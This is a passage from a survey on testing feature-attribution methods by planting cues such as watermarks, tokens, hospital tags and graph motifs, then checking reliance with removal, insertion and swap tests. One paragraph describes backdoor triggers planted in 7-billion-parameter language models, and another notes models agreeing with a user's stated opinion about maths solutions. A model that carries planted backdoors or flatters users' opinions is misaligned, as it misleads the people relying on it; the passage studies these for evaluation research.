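With *r* = 0.5, the swap test adds no information about reliance, since the accuracy already determines the result. It still takes little effort and can expose mistakes in the experiment. If a network scores 95% on ordinary test pictures and 30% after the swap, with enough pictures to rule out luck, then either the labels were not random or the swapping went wrong, perhaps because the first square left a mark.

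### Altered birds and beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues used this procedure to train 100 networks on photographs of birds. They planted five kinds of change, including blurring part of the image, adjusting its brightness and adding a watermark. They kept only the networks with a test accuracy above 95%, which were 70% of the total.

Zhou and colleagues weakened the connection between the birds and the labels, so the planted change was by far the best way to predict the labels, but 30% of the networks still did not learn to use it well enough. Those networks may have relied on the change to some extent, since any accuracy clearly above the ceiling proves some reliance. But an experimenter who looked only at the data would have graded attribution methods as if all 100 networks had learned to use the change equally well.

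On average, SHAP placed 69% of its scores in the region that the planted change affected. That region covered 40% of the image, so a map that spread its scores evenly would have placed 40% there. Because the labels were set by coin toss and the networks were more than 95% accurate, their answers followed the cue in more than 95% of pictures, and the bird could only rarely have determined the answer. Most of the 31% that SHAP placed outside the region is therefore hard to defend as a description of what determined the networks' answers.

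Even when only the planted cue predicts the label, a model could still have a legitimate use for other features. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) discusses "suppressors", features that carry no information about the label but help a model to read another feature that does. For instance, if the cue is a change in brightness, a network may need to look at the rest of the picture to judge whether one region is brighter than it should be. Random labels stop the rest of the picture from predicting the label, but they do not stop the network from using it in this way.

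Zhou and colleagues also tested attention, a mechanism in which a network gives each word a weight that determines how much the word contributes to a later step. People often read these weights as a measure of importance. The data were beer reviews in which the articles, words such as "a" and "the", indicated the reassigned label. The network's accuracy exceeded 97%, so it must have been using the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Someone reading the weights would have seen almost no sign that the articles mattered more than other words.

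A possible reason is that many networks mix information between neighbouring words before they compute attention. The weight on "beer" may then partly reflect the word "the" before it. If so, the network did use the articles, and it is a mistake to read each weight as the importance of the word at that position.

These low scores count against the methods, but a high score would be weaker evidence in their favour. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of photographs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first set, and on half of each in the second, so that it was unrelated to the animal. The third set had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first set did rely on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images watermarked in the same proportions as that set, and fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally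 common on cats and dogs.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to all the networks. The watermarked area received a much larger share of the attribution when a watermark was present, whichever set the network had been trained on. The presence of the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this share, while its connection with the animal during training explained at most 3%. The attribution maps looked similar to the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the network.

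A method could score well on a planted square watermark just by highlighting sharp edges. To check this, an experimenter can train a control model on pictures where the squares are unrelated to the labels, then show it and the original model the same test pictures. A good method should highlight the square much less for the control model.

### Other ways to weaken the original content

Experimenters can also keep the true labels and weaken the competing features by other means. These designs differ mainly in whether the experimenter can calculate a ceiling or has to estimate it.

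| Design | What happens to the competing content | Highest accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Label reassignment, two classes, *r* = 0.5 | It loses its connection with the label | 50%, by calculation |
| Crossing, six equally common shapes | It never had a connection with the label | About 17%, by calculation |
| A patch that overrides the content | It indicates a different label | Close to zero on images with the patch |
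| Two classes that look alike | It predicts the label weakly | Unknown, must be estimated |
| Blurring or masking | Some of it disappears | Unknown, must be estimated |

**Crossing** means combining two features so that one gives no information about the other, as in the benchmark that pasted every object equally often into every scene. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded drawings from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They randomly varied each shape's colour, size, angle and position. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds were new. Their networks named the shape correctly about 99% of the time.

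This is label reassignment in a different order. Placing a randomly chosen shape on an unrelated background has the same effect as giving the background a random label and then adding the matching shape, so the same proof applies, with a ceiling of one in six. Crossing allows the cue to be a varied, natural-looking object instead of a fixed mark, but the experimenter must be able to separate the cue from everything else. This is easier with a dog in a bedroom than with a lesion in a lung.

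Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that including the background in an attribution is "definitely an error". That goes a little too far because, as Clark and colleagues explain, a network may need the background next to an outline to find the outline, particularly when the shape is empty.

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) made small black images with every combination of three features: a letter (A, B or none), a large box (present or absent) and a small box (present or absent). They labelled these 12 combinations by a rule, such as "positive if both boxes are present", and trained a network on all of them. They then checked its accuracy on new images from each combination separately.

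This solves the problem of the tag and the lesion, where four rules scored the same because no X-ray had only one of the two. If the test set included every combination, each of those rules would give a different pattern of answers. In five of their seven settings, however, the rule left some combinations without a label. For example, under the rule "A is negative, B is positive", an image without a letter has no right answer, so the test can't establish how the network treats it.

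**An overriding patch** goes further than removing the connection between an image's content and its label. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, borrowed a technique from research on attacks against neural networks. They stamped a small patch on some ImageNet training images and gave them all the same target label, whatever they showed. In one example, a network classified any image with a yellow square as a tench, a kind of fish. A photograph of a harvester with the patch still contains evidence for "harvester", so a network that labels it "tench" is not basing that label on the harvester.

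The network still has to recognise harvesters when there is no patch, which makes it more like a model in real use. But the experimenter has to measure how often the patch overrides the content, because low overall training error does not establish this when few images have a patch. Lin and colleagues measured it, and also used the patch to test the explanation methods. They restored the original pixels in the region each method highlighted and counted how often the network went back to the correct label. For the VGG-16 network with a large patch in the corner, it did so on 24% to 64% of images, depending on the method.

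**Choosing classes that look alike** is simpler. If networks can barely tell two species of gull apart, a network trained with a watermark on one of them has few other useful cues. The experimenter can estimate the ceiling, meaning the best accuracy possible without the watermark, by training a network without it. But a better network might score much higher. With the true CIFAR-10 labels, a network with one hidden layer scored about 50% on test images in the experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, and Inception scored about 89%. Someone who had tried only the first network would have set the ceiling far too low and then mistaken Inception's better use of ordinary image features for reliance on a planted cue.

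Blurring or masking the original content has the same weakness. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves colours and the general layout. Masking an animal can leave an animal-shaped hole. Park and colleagues strongly reduce the evidence of the object in their test images, but do not assume that they have removed all of it.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses both crossing and masking, but on test images, not in training. It takes objects from nine broad categories and compares each object on a background from its own category with the same object on a randomly chosen background. As a stricter alternative, it compares the image with the own-category background to one whose background has been neutralised. If the two comparisons agree, the result probably does not depend on which background replaced the original. An experimenter who weakens content by masking could use a similar check, but agreement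 would still not give her a ceiling.

Label reassignment is the least demanding of these designs. The experimenter does not need to list the competing features, cut anything out of an image or find the best possible network. The main objection to label reassignment is that she has to give up the original task.

### Whether the tasks are too artificial

A pneumonia detector learns from X-rays in which many features predict pneumonia. A network trained on coloured squares and random labels has a much simpler task, so an attribution method's performance on one might be a poor predictor of its performance on the other.

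Zhou and colleagues reply that their tasks are like unit tests in software, which check one small part of a program on a case where the programmer knows the right answer. Passing does not prove that the whole program works, but failing shows that something is wrong. By the same reasoning, a method that can't find a coloured square when the square is the only useful feature should not be trusted to find a subtle artefact among many useful features.

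The reply assumes that methods do not get better as the task gets harder. Experiments by Kim and colleagues with letters and boxes support this. When the network's rule depended on a single object, most saliency methods put more than half of their attribution on that object, on average. When the rule depended on several objects, the average fell for every method and was mostly below half. Replacing the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums made the worst cases worse, even for the simple rules. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their results as a rough "optimistic upper bound" on how well the methods would do on real tasks.

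The unit-test reply is therefore convincing when a method fails the test. It gives much less support for ranking the methods that do well, because the method that is best at finding a watermark may not be best at finding a change in brightness, let alone a pattern spread across a lung. MIT News reports that the methods Zhou and colleagues tested were better at detecting a watermark than at showing that an image had none, so the choice of which class gets the mark could also affect a method's score. The researchers said they planned to study subtler and more realistic features.

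Others accept the artificiality because it gives them control. Zhang and colleagues, who built the networks in *AttributionLab* by hand, admit that their settings "may appear primitive" and compare them to a laboratory, where researchers can examine a method before anyone relies on it.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) combined real and synthetic examples because, they warn, findings from fully synthetic data may not hold for real data. They kept the original examples with their labels and added 20% more. For the new examples, they copied texts from the same collection, inserted special tokens that the collection did not contain, and let the tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, one token meant positive and another meant negative. In a harder version, every added text contained the same two tokens, and their order determined the label.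 Here they also put one of the two tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label, so a single token could appear where it predicted nothing.

In effect, they reassigned labels at random in the added examples and left the other labels alone. They then tested the models on texts that all contained the tokens. The models had learned the shortcut, since they scored at least 99.7% while control models trained only on the original data scored 50%. They could also still do the original task, as their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average.

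This design answers much of the objection, because the model has learned to use real language as well as the tokens, but it also proves something narrower. The 99.7% result shows that the tokens determine the answer in texts that contain the full shortcut, but not which words the model uses in an ordinary review. The design also works only for models that researchers train for the purpose. A hospital that wants to know whether its existing pneumonia detector relies on a metal token can't randomise the labels that the detector has already learned from.

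## The view that reliance must be measured on the trained model

The hospital can still test this by erasing the token from X-rays that contain it, running both versions through the detector and comparing the outputs. This measures reliance directly instead of inferring it from the training data.

Researchers who plant cues can also leave the task natural by keeping the original labels, adding a cue to one class, and testing the network after training. The network can then learn from real features as well as the cue, which answers most of the complaint that coloured squares and random labels are too artificial. However, the data no longer guarantee that the network relies on the cue, so the experimenter has to test every network she uses. The studies of captioned cabs and of birds on sky each used one such test, which is often not enough.

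### Four ways to change the input

- A removal test takes the cue out of inputs that have it.
- An insertion test adds the cue to inputs that lack it.
- A swap test replaces the cue with the one that belongs to another class, so that cue and content disagree.
- A cue-only test shows the model the cue with the competing content taken away.

The first two, removal and insertion, are enough to separate the four X-ray rules that had identical scores on ordinary test data. Removal takes the tag out of an X-ray that has both a lesion and a tag. Insertion adds a tag to an X-ray that has neither.

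| Rule the model follows | Removal: verdict before → after | Insertion: verdict before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Positive if tag | positive → negative | negative → positive |
| Positive if lesion | positive → positive | negative → negative |
| Positive if tag OR lesion | positive → positive | negative → positive |
| Positive if tag AND lesion | positive → negative | negative → negative |

Removing the signal changes the verdict under the tag rule and the AND rule, while inserting it changes the verdict under the tag rule and the OR rule. Both tests are therefore needed to distinguish the three rules. A change in either test proves reliance, but no change in one test doesn't rule it out, because the OR model's verdict stays the same after removal and the AND model's stays the same after insertion.

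The table also matters for grading attribution methods. Before giving the tag all the credit on an X-ray that has both features, an experimenter needs to see a change in both columns.

A swap test adds nothing here because the cue for a negative X-ray is the absence of a tag, so swapping cues just means removing the tag from positive X-rays and inserting it into negative ones. A swap test becomes useful when each class has its own cue, such as one hospital's tag on the positives and another's on the negatives. A cue-only test might put the tag on a blank film. Under the four idealised rules, the result would match that of the insertion test, since neither image has a lesion. A real network could treat the two images differently, because a healthy lung contains evidence for "negative" that may outweigh the tag, while a blank film has no such evidence.

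All of these tests work best when they compare an input with an altered copy of itself. Ravuru and Srivastava start with an easier comparison. They take examples that have a surface pattern but not its usual label, and check whether the classifier predicts that label more often for them than for examples without the pattern. They use this only as a screen, because texts with the pattern may differ from the others in many ways. To conclude that the classifier relies on the pattern, they also require that removing it from the same texts lowers the label's average probability by more than 0.03, and that the drop is statistically significant.

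The result of a removal test also depends on what replaces the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 word features that predicted sentiment in film reviews and found no reliance on any of them, with an average change in probability below 0.01. Their edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so the edited text presumably expressed the same opinion in other words, and a classifier that reads sentiment words would hardly react. They consider this the right result, since such words are part of what the task measures. With a planted cue, the experimenter must make sure the replacement doesn't carry the same information.

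### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues made an insertion test the entry requirement for their models. Besides the hospital tag, they planted a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each linked to a single class. They used hand X-rays in five age groups, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Their measure is called the spurious score:

spurious score = P( *f*(*x* + cue) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

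Here *f*(*x*) is the class that the model predicts for an input *x* without the cue, and *j* is the class linked to the cue. Suppose an experimenter has 200 untagged hand X-rays and the model classifies 40 of them as pre-puberty, the tag's class. She sets those aside and adds the tag to the other 160. If 144 of them switch to pre-puberty, the score is 144/160 = 0.9. Without the condition *f*(*x*) ≠ *j*, the 40 would count as successes even though the tag had not changed their predicted class.

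Adebayo and colleagues call a model "spurious" if its score is above 0.85 for one of the signals. They call it "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The normal models serve as controls.

This is a large improvement on assuming reliance. A score of 0.9 means that the tag changes the prediction for 90% of the X-rays tested. But the score only measures the effect of inserting a tag, so a model that predicts pre-puberty when it detects a tag OR a young hand can still score 1. The untagged X-rays that the model already classifies as pre-puberty could reveal that it also responds to young hands, but the score excludes them. An OR rule is quite plausible here, because the network has to learn about hands anyway to tell the other four age groups apart.

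Adebayo and colleagues grade attribution maps by comparing them with an ideal map that gives all the credit to the planted signal. Whether that is justified depends on the image. If the model classifies an adult hand as post-puberty without the tag and as pre-puberty with it, the tag deserves the credit even under an OR rule, because nothing about the hand suggests pre-puberty and removing the tag reverses the prediction. On a young child's hand, the OR model would predict pre-puberty with or without the tag. A map that highlights the bones could then be accurate but would be graded as wrong.

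Adebayo and colleagues show maps for one tagged hand from each of the five age groups, so both situations occur. An experimenter could avoid the problem by grading maps only on images where adding the tag changed the model's prediction. This would also address the threshold, which lets a model count as spurious even if the tag fails to change its prediction on nearly 15% of images. Alternatively, she could remove the tag from tagged pre-puberty hands and keep only the models that then misclassify them.

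A model can also depend on the tag and still get a low score. If it predicts pre-puberty only when it detects both a tag and a young hand, adding the tag changes its prediction only for young hands. Its score is then the share of young hands among the untagged X-rays, so it would count as normal if they made up less than a tenth. This matters less for a control model trained without tags, because it could not have learned to require one.

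### Patched ships and unpatched dogs

An experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* used both tests and got different results. Bacha and George trained small networks to tell dogs, ships and cars apart, and put a coloured square in the corner of some of the dog pictures used for training. They varied the share of these pictures with the square in 17 steps from 0% to 100%, and trained a new network for each share. For insertion, they added the square to test pictures of ships and measured how many the network still recognised. For removal, they measured accuracy on pictures of dogs without the square.

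As the share of training dogs with the square rose, the networks soon began to classify patched ships as dogs, but they still recognised unpatched dogs until nearly all the training dogs had the square. Over a wide range of shares, the networks roughly followed an OR rule, classifying an image as a dog if it contained a square or a dog. Testing only by inserting the square would have suggested that the networks relied on the square instead of the dog, while testing only by removing it would have suggested that it hardly mattered.

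This is unsurprising given the training data. The square appeared only on dogs, so nothing in training contradicted the link. But as long as some dogs had no square, the network also had to recognise dogs by their appearance. The same is likely whenever a cue marks only part of a class.

### Special tokens in text

Bastings and colleagues built their check into a protocol for testing attribution methods on text. The experimenter trains one model on data with added shortcut examples and a control model of the same design on the original data. Before looking at any explanation, she verifies that the first model has learned the shortcut and that the control cannot do the same task. She then checks whether each method ranks the shortcut's tokens at the top.

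They used three types of shortcut:

| Shortcut | What determines the label |
|---|---|
| Single token | One token means class 0, another means class 1 |
| Token in context | The same two tokens, but only if a third token is also in the text |
| Ordered pair | Both tokens are present, and the first to appear gives the label |

For the second and third types, they scattered single tokens through some of the original texts, which would mislead a model that reacted to one token alone. They tried all three shortcuts on short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, with two kinds of network, BERT and the older LSTM.

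Accuracy on texts with the shortcut was at least 99.7%, compared with 50% for the control models. This result is informative because each label was random, regardless of the text, so a glowing review was as likely to get the negative token as the positive one.

Suppose half the reviews are positive in content and a coin toss decides the token. Four models that read the reviews and tokens without error would score as follows.

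| Rule the model follows | Token and review agree | Token and review disagree | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive if positive token | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Positive if positive review | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Positive if either is positive | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Positive only if both are positive | 100% | 50% | 75% |

If the experimenter had kept the original labels and added matching tokens, only the first column would exist and all four rules would score 100%. With independent labels, half of the test set is a swap test, so only a model that follows the tokens almost regardless of the review can reach 99.7% accuracy. Bastings and colleagues also tried test texts in which the tokens always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

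The margin is smaller for the Wikipedia comments, because only 9% of them are toxic. A model that predicts "toxic" if it detects either the toxic token or toxic language would be wrong only when a toxic comment got the harmless token. That happens in about 4.5% of cases, so the model would score 95.5%. An accuracy of 99.7% still excludes this rule, but a threshold of 95% would not.

The control model's score of 50% confirms that ordinary sentiment or toxicity does not predict the new labels. A higher score would have revealed a mistake, such as leaving the original labels in place. The control would not catch every mistake, because if longer texts had received more positive tokens, a model trained to judge sentiment might still have scored about 50%. The random draw rules out such links, and the control is a check on whether the experimenter did the draw properly.

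Bastings and colleagues had already established that the models relied on the shortcuts, so they could attribute poor token rankings to the methods that produced them. One common method multiplies the gradient by the input. For the single-token shortcut, it ranked the right token first every time with the LSTM models, but only 29% to 59% of the time with BERT. Ranking tokens by the size of the gradient alone worked far better for BERT. At least 99% of the top-ranked tokens were correct in seven of the nine settings.

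The two-token shortcuts are harder to grade because high accuracy proves that the model relies on the pair, but not that it relies on both tokens equally. For the LSTM models, the gradient's size usually identified about half of the right tokens. Bastings and colleagues count this as a poor result, and it probably is, but some of the imbalance could come from the models relying more on one token than the other.

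### Planted cues in language models

Several recent studies have run such checks on language models that were first trained on general text and then trained further, or fine-tuned, on data with planted cues. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on film reviews. They made one actor's name appear only in positive reviews (the "Good" actor) and another's only in negative ones (the "Bad" actor). These names occurred in 0.3% of the training reviews. They then tested the model on three versions of each review, one with the original name, one with the Good actor's name and one with the Bad actor's.

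| Accuracy on | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Their summary measure is the average loss of accuracy when the name contradicts the review:

½ × [(84.1 − 54.3) + (69.9 − 33.4)] ≈ 33 percentage points

The names matter, but the model still correctly classified more than half of the positive reviews that named the Bad actor. An ideal map that gave the name all the credit would be wrong for many of these reviews. When the names occurred in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a contradictory name. An experimenter could hardly have guessed that going from 0.3% to 1% would matter so much.

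Eshuijs and colleagues also compared the Bad actor with random names, to check whether any change of name would affect the model. Accuracy on positive reviews was 83.1% with a random name and 63.5% with the Bad actor, so the particular name caused the drop.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) applies an insertion test to much larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with about seven billion parameters each. The planted cues are backdoor triggers, pieces of text that an attacker links to a chosen label during training. Across the main experiments, the models gave the attacker's label to at least 98.7% of texts with the trigger, and their accuracy on ordinary texts was between 84.0% and 96.8%. Some texts with the trigger might have got that label anyway, but even if half of them would have, the trigger must have switched at least 97.4% of the rest. The accuracy on ordinary texts shows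 that these models also use the content when there is no trigger, so removing the trigger from a text that already belongs to the attacker's class might not change the label.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) ran some of the most informative checks in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, although their aim was to correct models that rely on shortcuts, not to grade explanations. They fine-tuned six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the planted cue was a sentence such as "I think this solution is incorrect". In the other, it judged whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue was the person's gender. One value of the cue appeared in 95% of the training examples in one class and 5% of those in the other, and they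 reversed these proportions for the test.

They measure the effect of a swap in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a label divided by the probability of the alternative. For a text *x* with the cue set to *s* or to *s*′, the shift is

*d*(*s*, *s*′) = logit *f*(*x* with *s*) − logit *f*(*x* with *s*′)

where *f* is the probability that the model gives to class 1. This registers changes too small to switch the answer. It also allows a prediction. Suppose the model has learned the training proportions exactly, and that within each occupation gender is unrelated to the rest of the biography. Each gender then multiplies or divides the odds by 95/5 = 19, so swapping it changes the odds by a factor of 19² = 361. If the rest of a biography fits both occupations equally well, changing the gender would move the probability from 5% to 95%.

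Their AUCs, averaged over the six models, let readers compare performance with the reversed cue to performance with no cue, before and after fine-tuning.

| Models and test data | Maths solutions | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, cue reversed | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| Before fine-tuning, cue removed | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| After fine-tuning, cue reversed | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| After fine-tuning, cue removed | 0.66 | 0.92 |

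In the occupation task, the models hardly used gender before fine-tuning and used it heavily afterwards, so the planted link created the reliance. In the maths task, the original models already relied on the cue. Their AUC of 0.11 means that they ranked right and wrong solutions almost backwards, because they tended to agree with whatever opinion the user had stated. This doesn't matter for grading an attribution method, since the models rely on the opinion either way. But someone who tested only the fine-tuned models would have concluded that the planting caused the reliance, when most of it was already there.

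The fine-tuned models also learned a great deal from the rest of the biography, since they still separated attorneys from paralegals with an AUC of 0.92 when gender was removed. The occupation figures are averages, so they don't establish that any one of the six models relied on gender. Explaining a particular model's predictions would require that model's own results.

### Why maps and probes cannot replace these tests

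Using saliency maps to check whether a model relies on the cue is circular in an experiment designed to test saliency maps. If the experimenter keeps only models whose maps highlight the cue, and then grades the maps by whether they highlight the cue, the method is sure to do well. Using a different attribution method for the check does not solve this, because someone would first have to show that the other method is reliable.

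Adebayo and colleagues trained controls that show how badly such a check could fail. They scored each map's visual similarity to the ideal map, with 1 meaning identical. For the dog breeds with a planted tag, maps from the gradient method averaged 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. An experimenter who used these maps to pick out the models that relied on the tag would have done slightly worse than chance. Maps can also miss real reliance. For models that relied on the blurred background, no method averaged above 0.35 in any of the three tasks.

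*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses its own maps to confirm that a network relied on the red square planted on images of sheep. The maps may well be right, but the better evidence is that the network misclassified sheep when the square was absent. Grad-CAM, a standard method, mostly highlighted the animal in one of these misclassified images, which had no square to highlight.

A probe avoids the circularity because it reads the model's activations and not its explanations, but it tests only whether the model encodes the cue, and it may not establish even that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a probe can succeed by detecting something correlated with its target, for example by identifying parts of speech from how common the words are. Planted data make this mistake more likely. If every X-ray with a lesion has a tag and no other X-ray does, a probe trained to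 detect the tag could learn to detect the lesion instead. The experimenter would have to train the probe on X-rays where the tag and the lesion occur separately, and with those X-rays she could run the removal and insertion tests directly.

Even an accurate probe may be reading information that the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that uses the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict whether a statement is true. The study split the activations into features and switched off different groups of them. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Switching off an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and switching off random ones changed 1%.

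The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could easily read the count from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but changing those parts did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing them affected the answer, but a probe could read the count only poorly. An experimenter who used only probes would have looked for the computation in the wrong layer.

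A network's activations provide evidence of reliance when the experimenter changes them and records the effect on the output. Eshuijs and colleagues did this with the actors' names. They gave GPT-2 a positive review with a random name, but copied in some of the activations that the Bad actor's name had produced. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, 57% of the drop caused by the name itself.

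## The view that only a hand-built network gives a known answer

Tests on a trained network show how it responds to particular changes, but the experimenter still has to infer the rule behind those responses. Zhang and colleagues think she can know the rule for certain only if she writes it into the network by setting the weights by hand instead of training them.

The argument for this view starts from the Rashomon effect: many equally accurate models can use different information. Suppose a network perfectly separates pictures of squares from pictures of circles. It may detect the whole square, only the straight sides or only the corners, and its accuracy is the same in each case. An experimenter who treats the whole square as the known answer will give a low score to a saliency map that highlights only the corners, even if the network uses only the corners.

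Zhang and colleagues object that researchers who plant features assume the model uses "all and only" those features. Either part of this assumption can be wrong on its own. If the planted feature is a square, for example, the network might detect only its corners, or it might also react to the background.

### A demonstration with two images

Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two images, one per class, to show that perfect accuracy is not enough. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. After the network had learned both, they split each image into two, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network classified both edge images correctly, but only one of the two central images. They conclude that it ignored the central objects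 completely.

The edge objects were clearly enough for the network. The 50% result for the central objects is weaker evidence than it looks, because it only means that the network gave the same answer to both images. A network could, for example, add up a score and answer "round" if the total is positive. A round object would add 6 at the edge or 2 in the centre, and a rectangle would subtract the same amounts. The network would also add a constant 5 to every image.

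| Central object | Edge object | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | Round | 13 | round |
| Rectangle | Rectangle | −3 | rectangle |
| None | Round | 11 | round |
| None | Rectangle | −1 | rectangle |
| Round | None | 7 | round |
| Rectangle | None | 3 | round |
| Round | Rectangle | 1 | round |

The first six rows reproduce the reported results exactly, with 100% on the full images, 100% on the edge objects and 50% on the central ones. But this network does use the centre. The last row shows that its answer changes when the experimenter swaps the central rectangle in the two-rectangle image for a round object. Running the same swap test on the real network would establish whether it ignored the centre.

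The demonstration still supports the general point, since either network reaches 100% without giving the two objects the equal roles the designers intended. But it used only two training images, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. The stacked digits and photographs are better evidence, because four standard networks trained on a large set of these images left a perfectly predictive half of each image unused.

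### Planted shapes in graphs

Researchers who study graph neural networks have found the same problem in their standard benchmarks. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds. Each layer of a graph network updates every node's state using its neighbours' states, so after two layers a node's state can depend only on nodes up to two steps away. To make a benchmark, experimenters generate a random graph, attach a small shape called a motif, and let the motif determine the label. They then check whether an explanation method picks out the motif's nodes.

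Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, examined when this check misleads. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarises the pitfalls they identified, two of which directly concern what a network relies on. A network may treat one class as the default and look only for the other class's motif, or it may need only part of a motif. In both cases, an explanation method that describes the network correctly will not highlight the full planted shape.

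Both problems occur in trained networks. Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022), in *DT+GNN*, found them by making graph networks whose rules people can read. They trained a network in which each node is always in one of a few states. They then replaced each part of the network with a decision tree fitted to that part's recorded inputs and outputs. A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether a node has more than two neighbours in a certain state.

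One of their benchmarks contains graphs with either a five-node cycle or a house, which is a square with a triangle on top. The readable network classified these graphs with 100% accuracy. Its final rule was to answer "house" if at least five nodes were in the state that marks a house, and "cycle" otherwise, so it had learned nothing about cycles. Deleting the cycle from a graph would not change the network's answer. An explanation that ignores the cycle is therefore reasonable, but the benchmark counts it as a failure.

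Another benchmark attaches six-node cycles to a large tree, and the network has to identify which nodes belong to a cycle. Apart from the root, no node in the tree has exactly two neighbours, while most nodes in a cycle do, so the readable network checked whether each node was next to one with two neighbours. It classified nodes in its second layer, so the node on the opposite side of the cycle, three steps away, could not have affected the result. Yet the benchmark's expected explanation includes all six nodes. Planted houses have a similar problem. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the smaller squares and triangles were nearly as good at producing the right prediction.

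Faber and colleagues also warn that if the motif always lies right next to the node in question, a method that just highlights the nearest neighbours will get a high score without describing the network. They add that if the network performs badly, a low score may be due to the network rather than the method.

### One extra edge

A network can also solve a benchmark by a rule unrelated to the motif's shape. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) calculated the average number of connections per node for each graph in four benchmarks. In three of them, the averages for the two classes did not overlap.

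| Benchmark | Class 0 | Class 1 | Average connections, class 0 | Average connections, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2grid | No motif | 3×3 grid | 1.87–1.93 | 2.20–2.40 |
| BA2Motif | Five-node cycle | House | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| GridHouse | Grid or house | Grid and house | 2.06–2.30 | 2.34–2.50 |
| HouseColors | Blue house | Green house | 2.03–2.35 | 2.03–2.35 |

Each edge connects two nodes, so a graph's average degree is twice its number of edges divided by its number of nodes. A BA2Motif graph has 25 nodes, so 25 edges give an average degree of 2.00 and 26 edges give 2.08. A five-node cycle has five edges and a house has six, so a network can tell the classes apart by whether the graph has one extra edge.

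This proves that a second perfect rule exists, but not that any network learned it. To find out which rule their networks used, Fontanesi and colleagues compared attribution scores with two possible answers, one marking the motif and the other marking all nodes with at least three connections. They measured agreement on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a recursive network, which applies the same update many times, one attribution method's agreement with the motif was only 0.70 to 0.81 across the three benchmarks, while its agreement with the highly connected nodes was 1.0 in all three. For two other designs, the scores agreed better with the motif in several cases, although all the networks had perfect accuracy.

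Using attribution methods to discover the rule would be circular in an experiment that tests attribution methods. There is some reason to trust the method used here, CAM, because the network's final score is a sum with one term for each node, and CAM outputs those terms. But each term also contains information from other nodes, so a large term does not prove that the node itself was important. An experimenter could test the rule directly by taking a BA2Motif graph that has a cycle and adding one edge elsewhere in the graph. If the network then classifies the graph as a "house", it was counting edges.

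Better evidence comes from a follow-up by the same researchers, *Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks*. Fontanesi and colleagues varied the number of layers, including networks with only one, and kept only settings with over 90% accuracy. All nodes in these benchmarks start with the same uninformative features, so after one layer a node's state can reflect only how many neighbours it has. This shows, without any attribution method, that a one-layer network that solves the task must be using the numbers of connections, because it cannot recognise a house or a cycle as a shape.

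With more layers, the same kind of network agreed better with the motif. On BA2Motif, a standard design called GIN scored 0.78 for the motif and 1.00 for the connections with one layer, but 0.96 and 0.61 with five. At two layers, the result varied between networks. Those with small weights after training agreed better with the connections, and those with large weights with the motif. This evidence also depends on CAM. If it is right, an experimenter could fix both the data and the architecture and still not know which rule her network would learn.

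### Better data or no training

Graph researchers kept training networks after these findings, and Faber and colleagues designed new benchmarks that avoid the pitfalls. In one, a graph has ten red nodes, ten blue nodes and 1,980 white ones, and the network has to decide whether each white node has more red or more blue neighbours. The answer depends on comparing the two counts, so the network cannot treat blue as a default and look only for red.

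Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, also look for a solution in the data. They accept that several rules can produce the same labels and that a trained network may use a different rule from the one the benchmark records. They built a graph generator meant to avoid this, and when a graph has several valid explanations, they compare a method's output with each and keep the best match. This avoids marking a method down for finding a valid alternative, but it also gives credit for an alternative that the network does not use, because the scoring does not check which explanation the network relies on.

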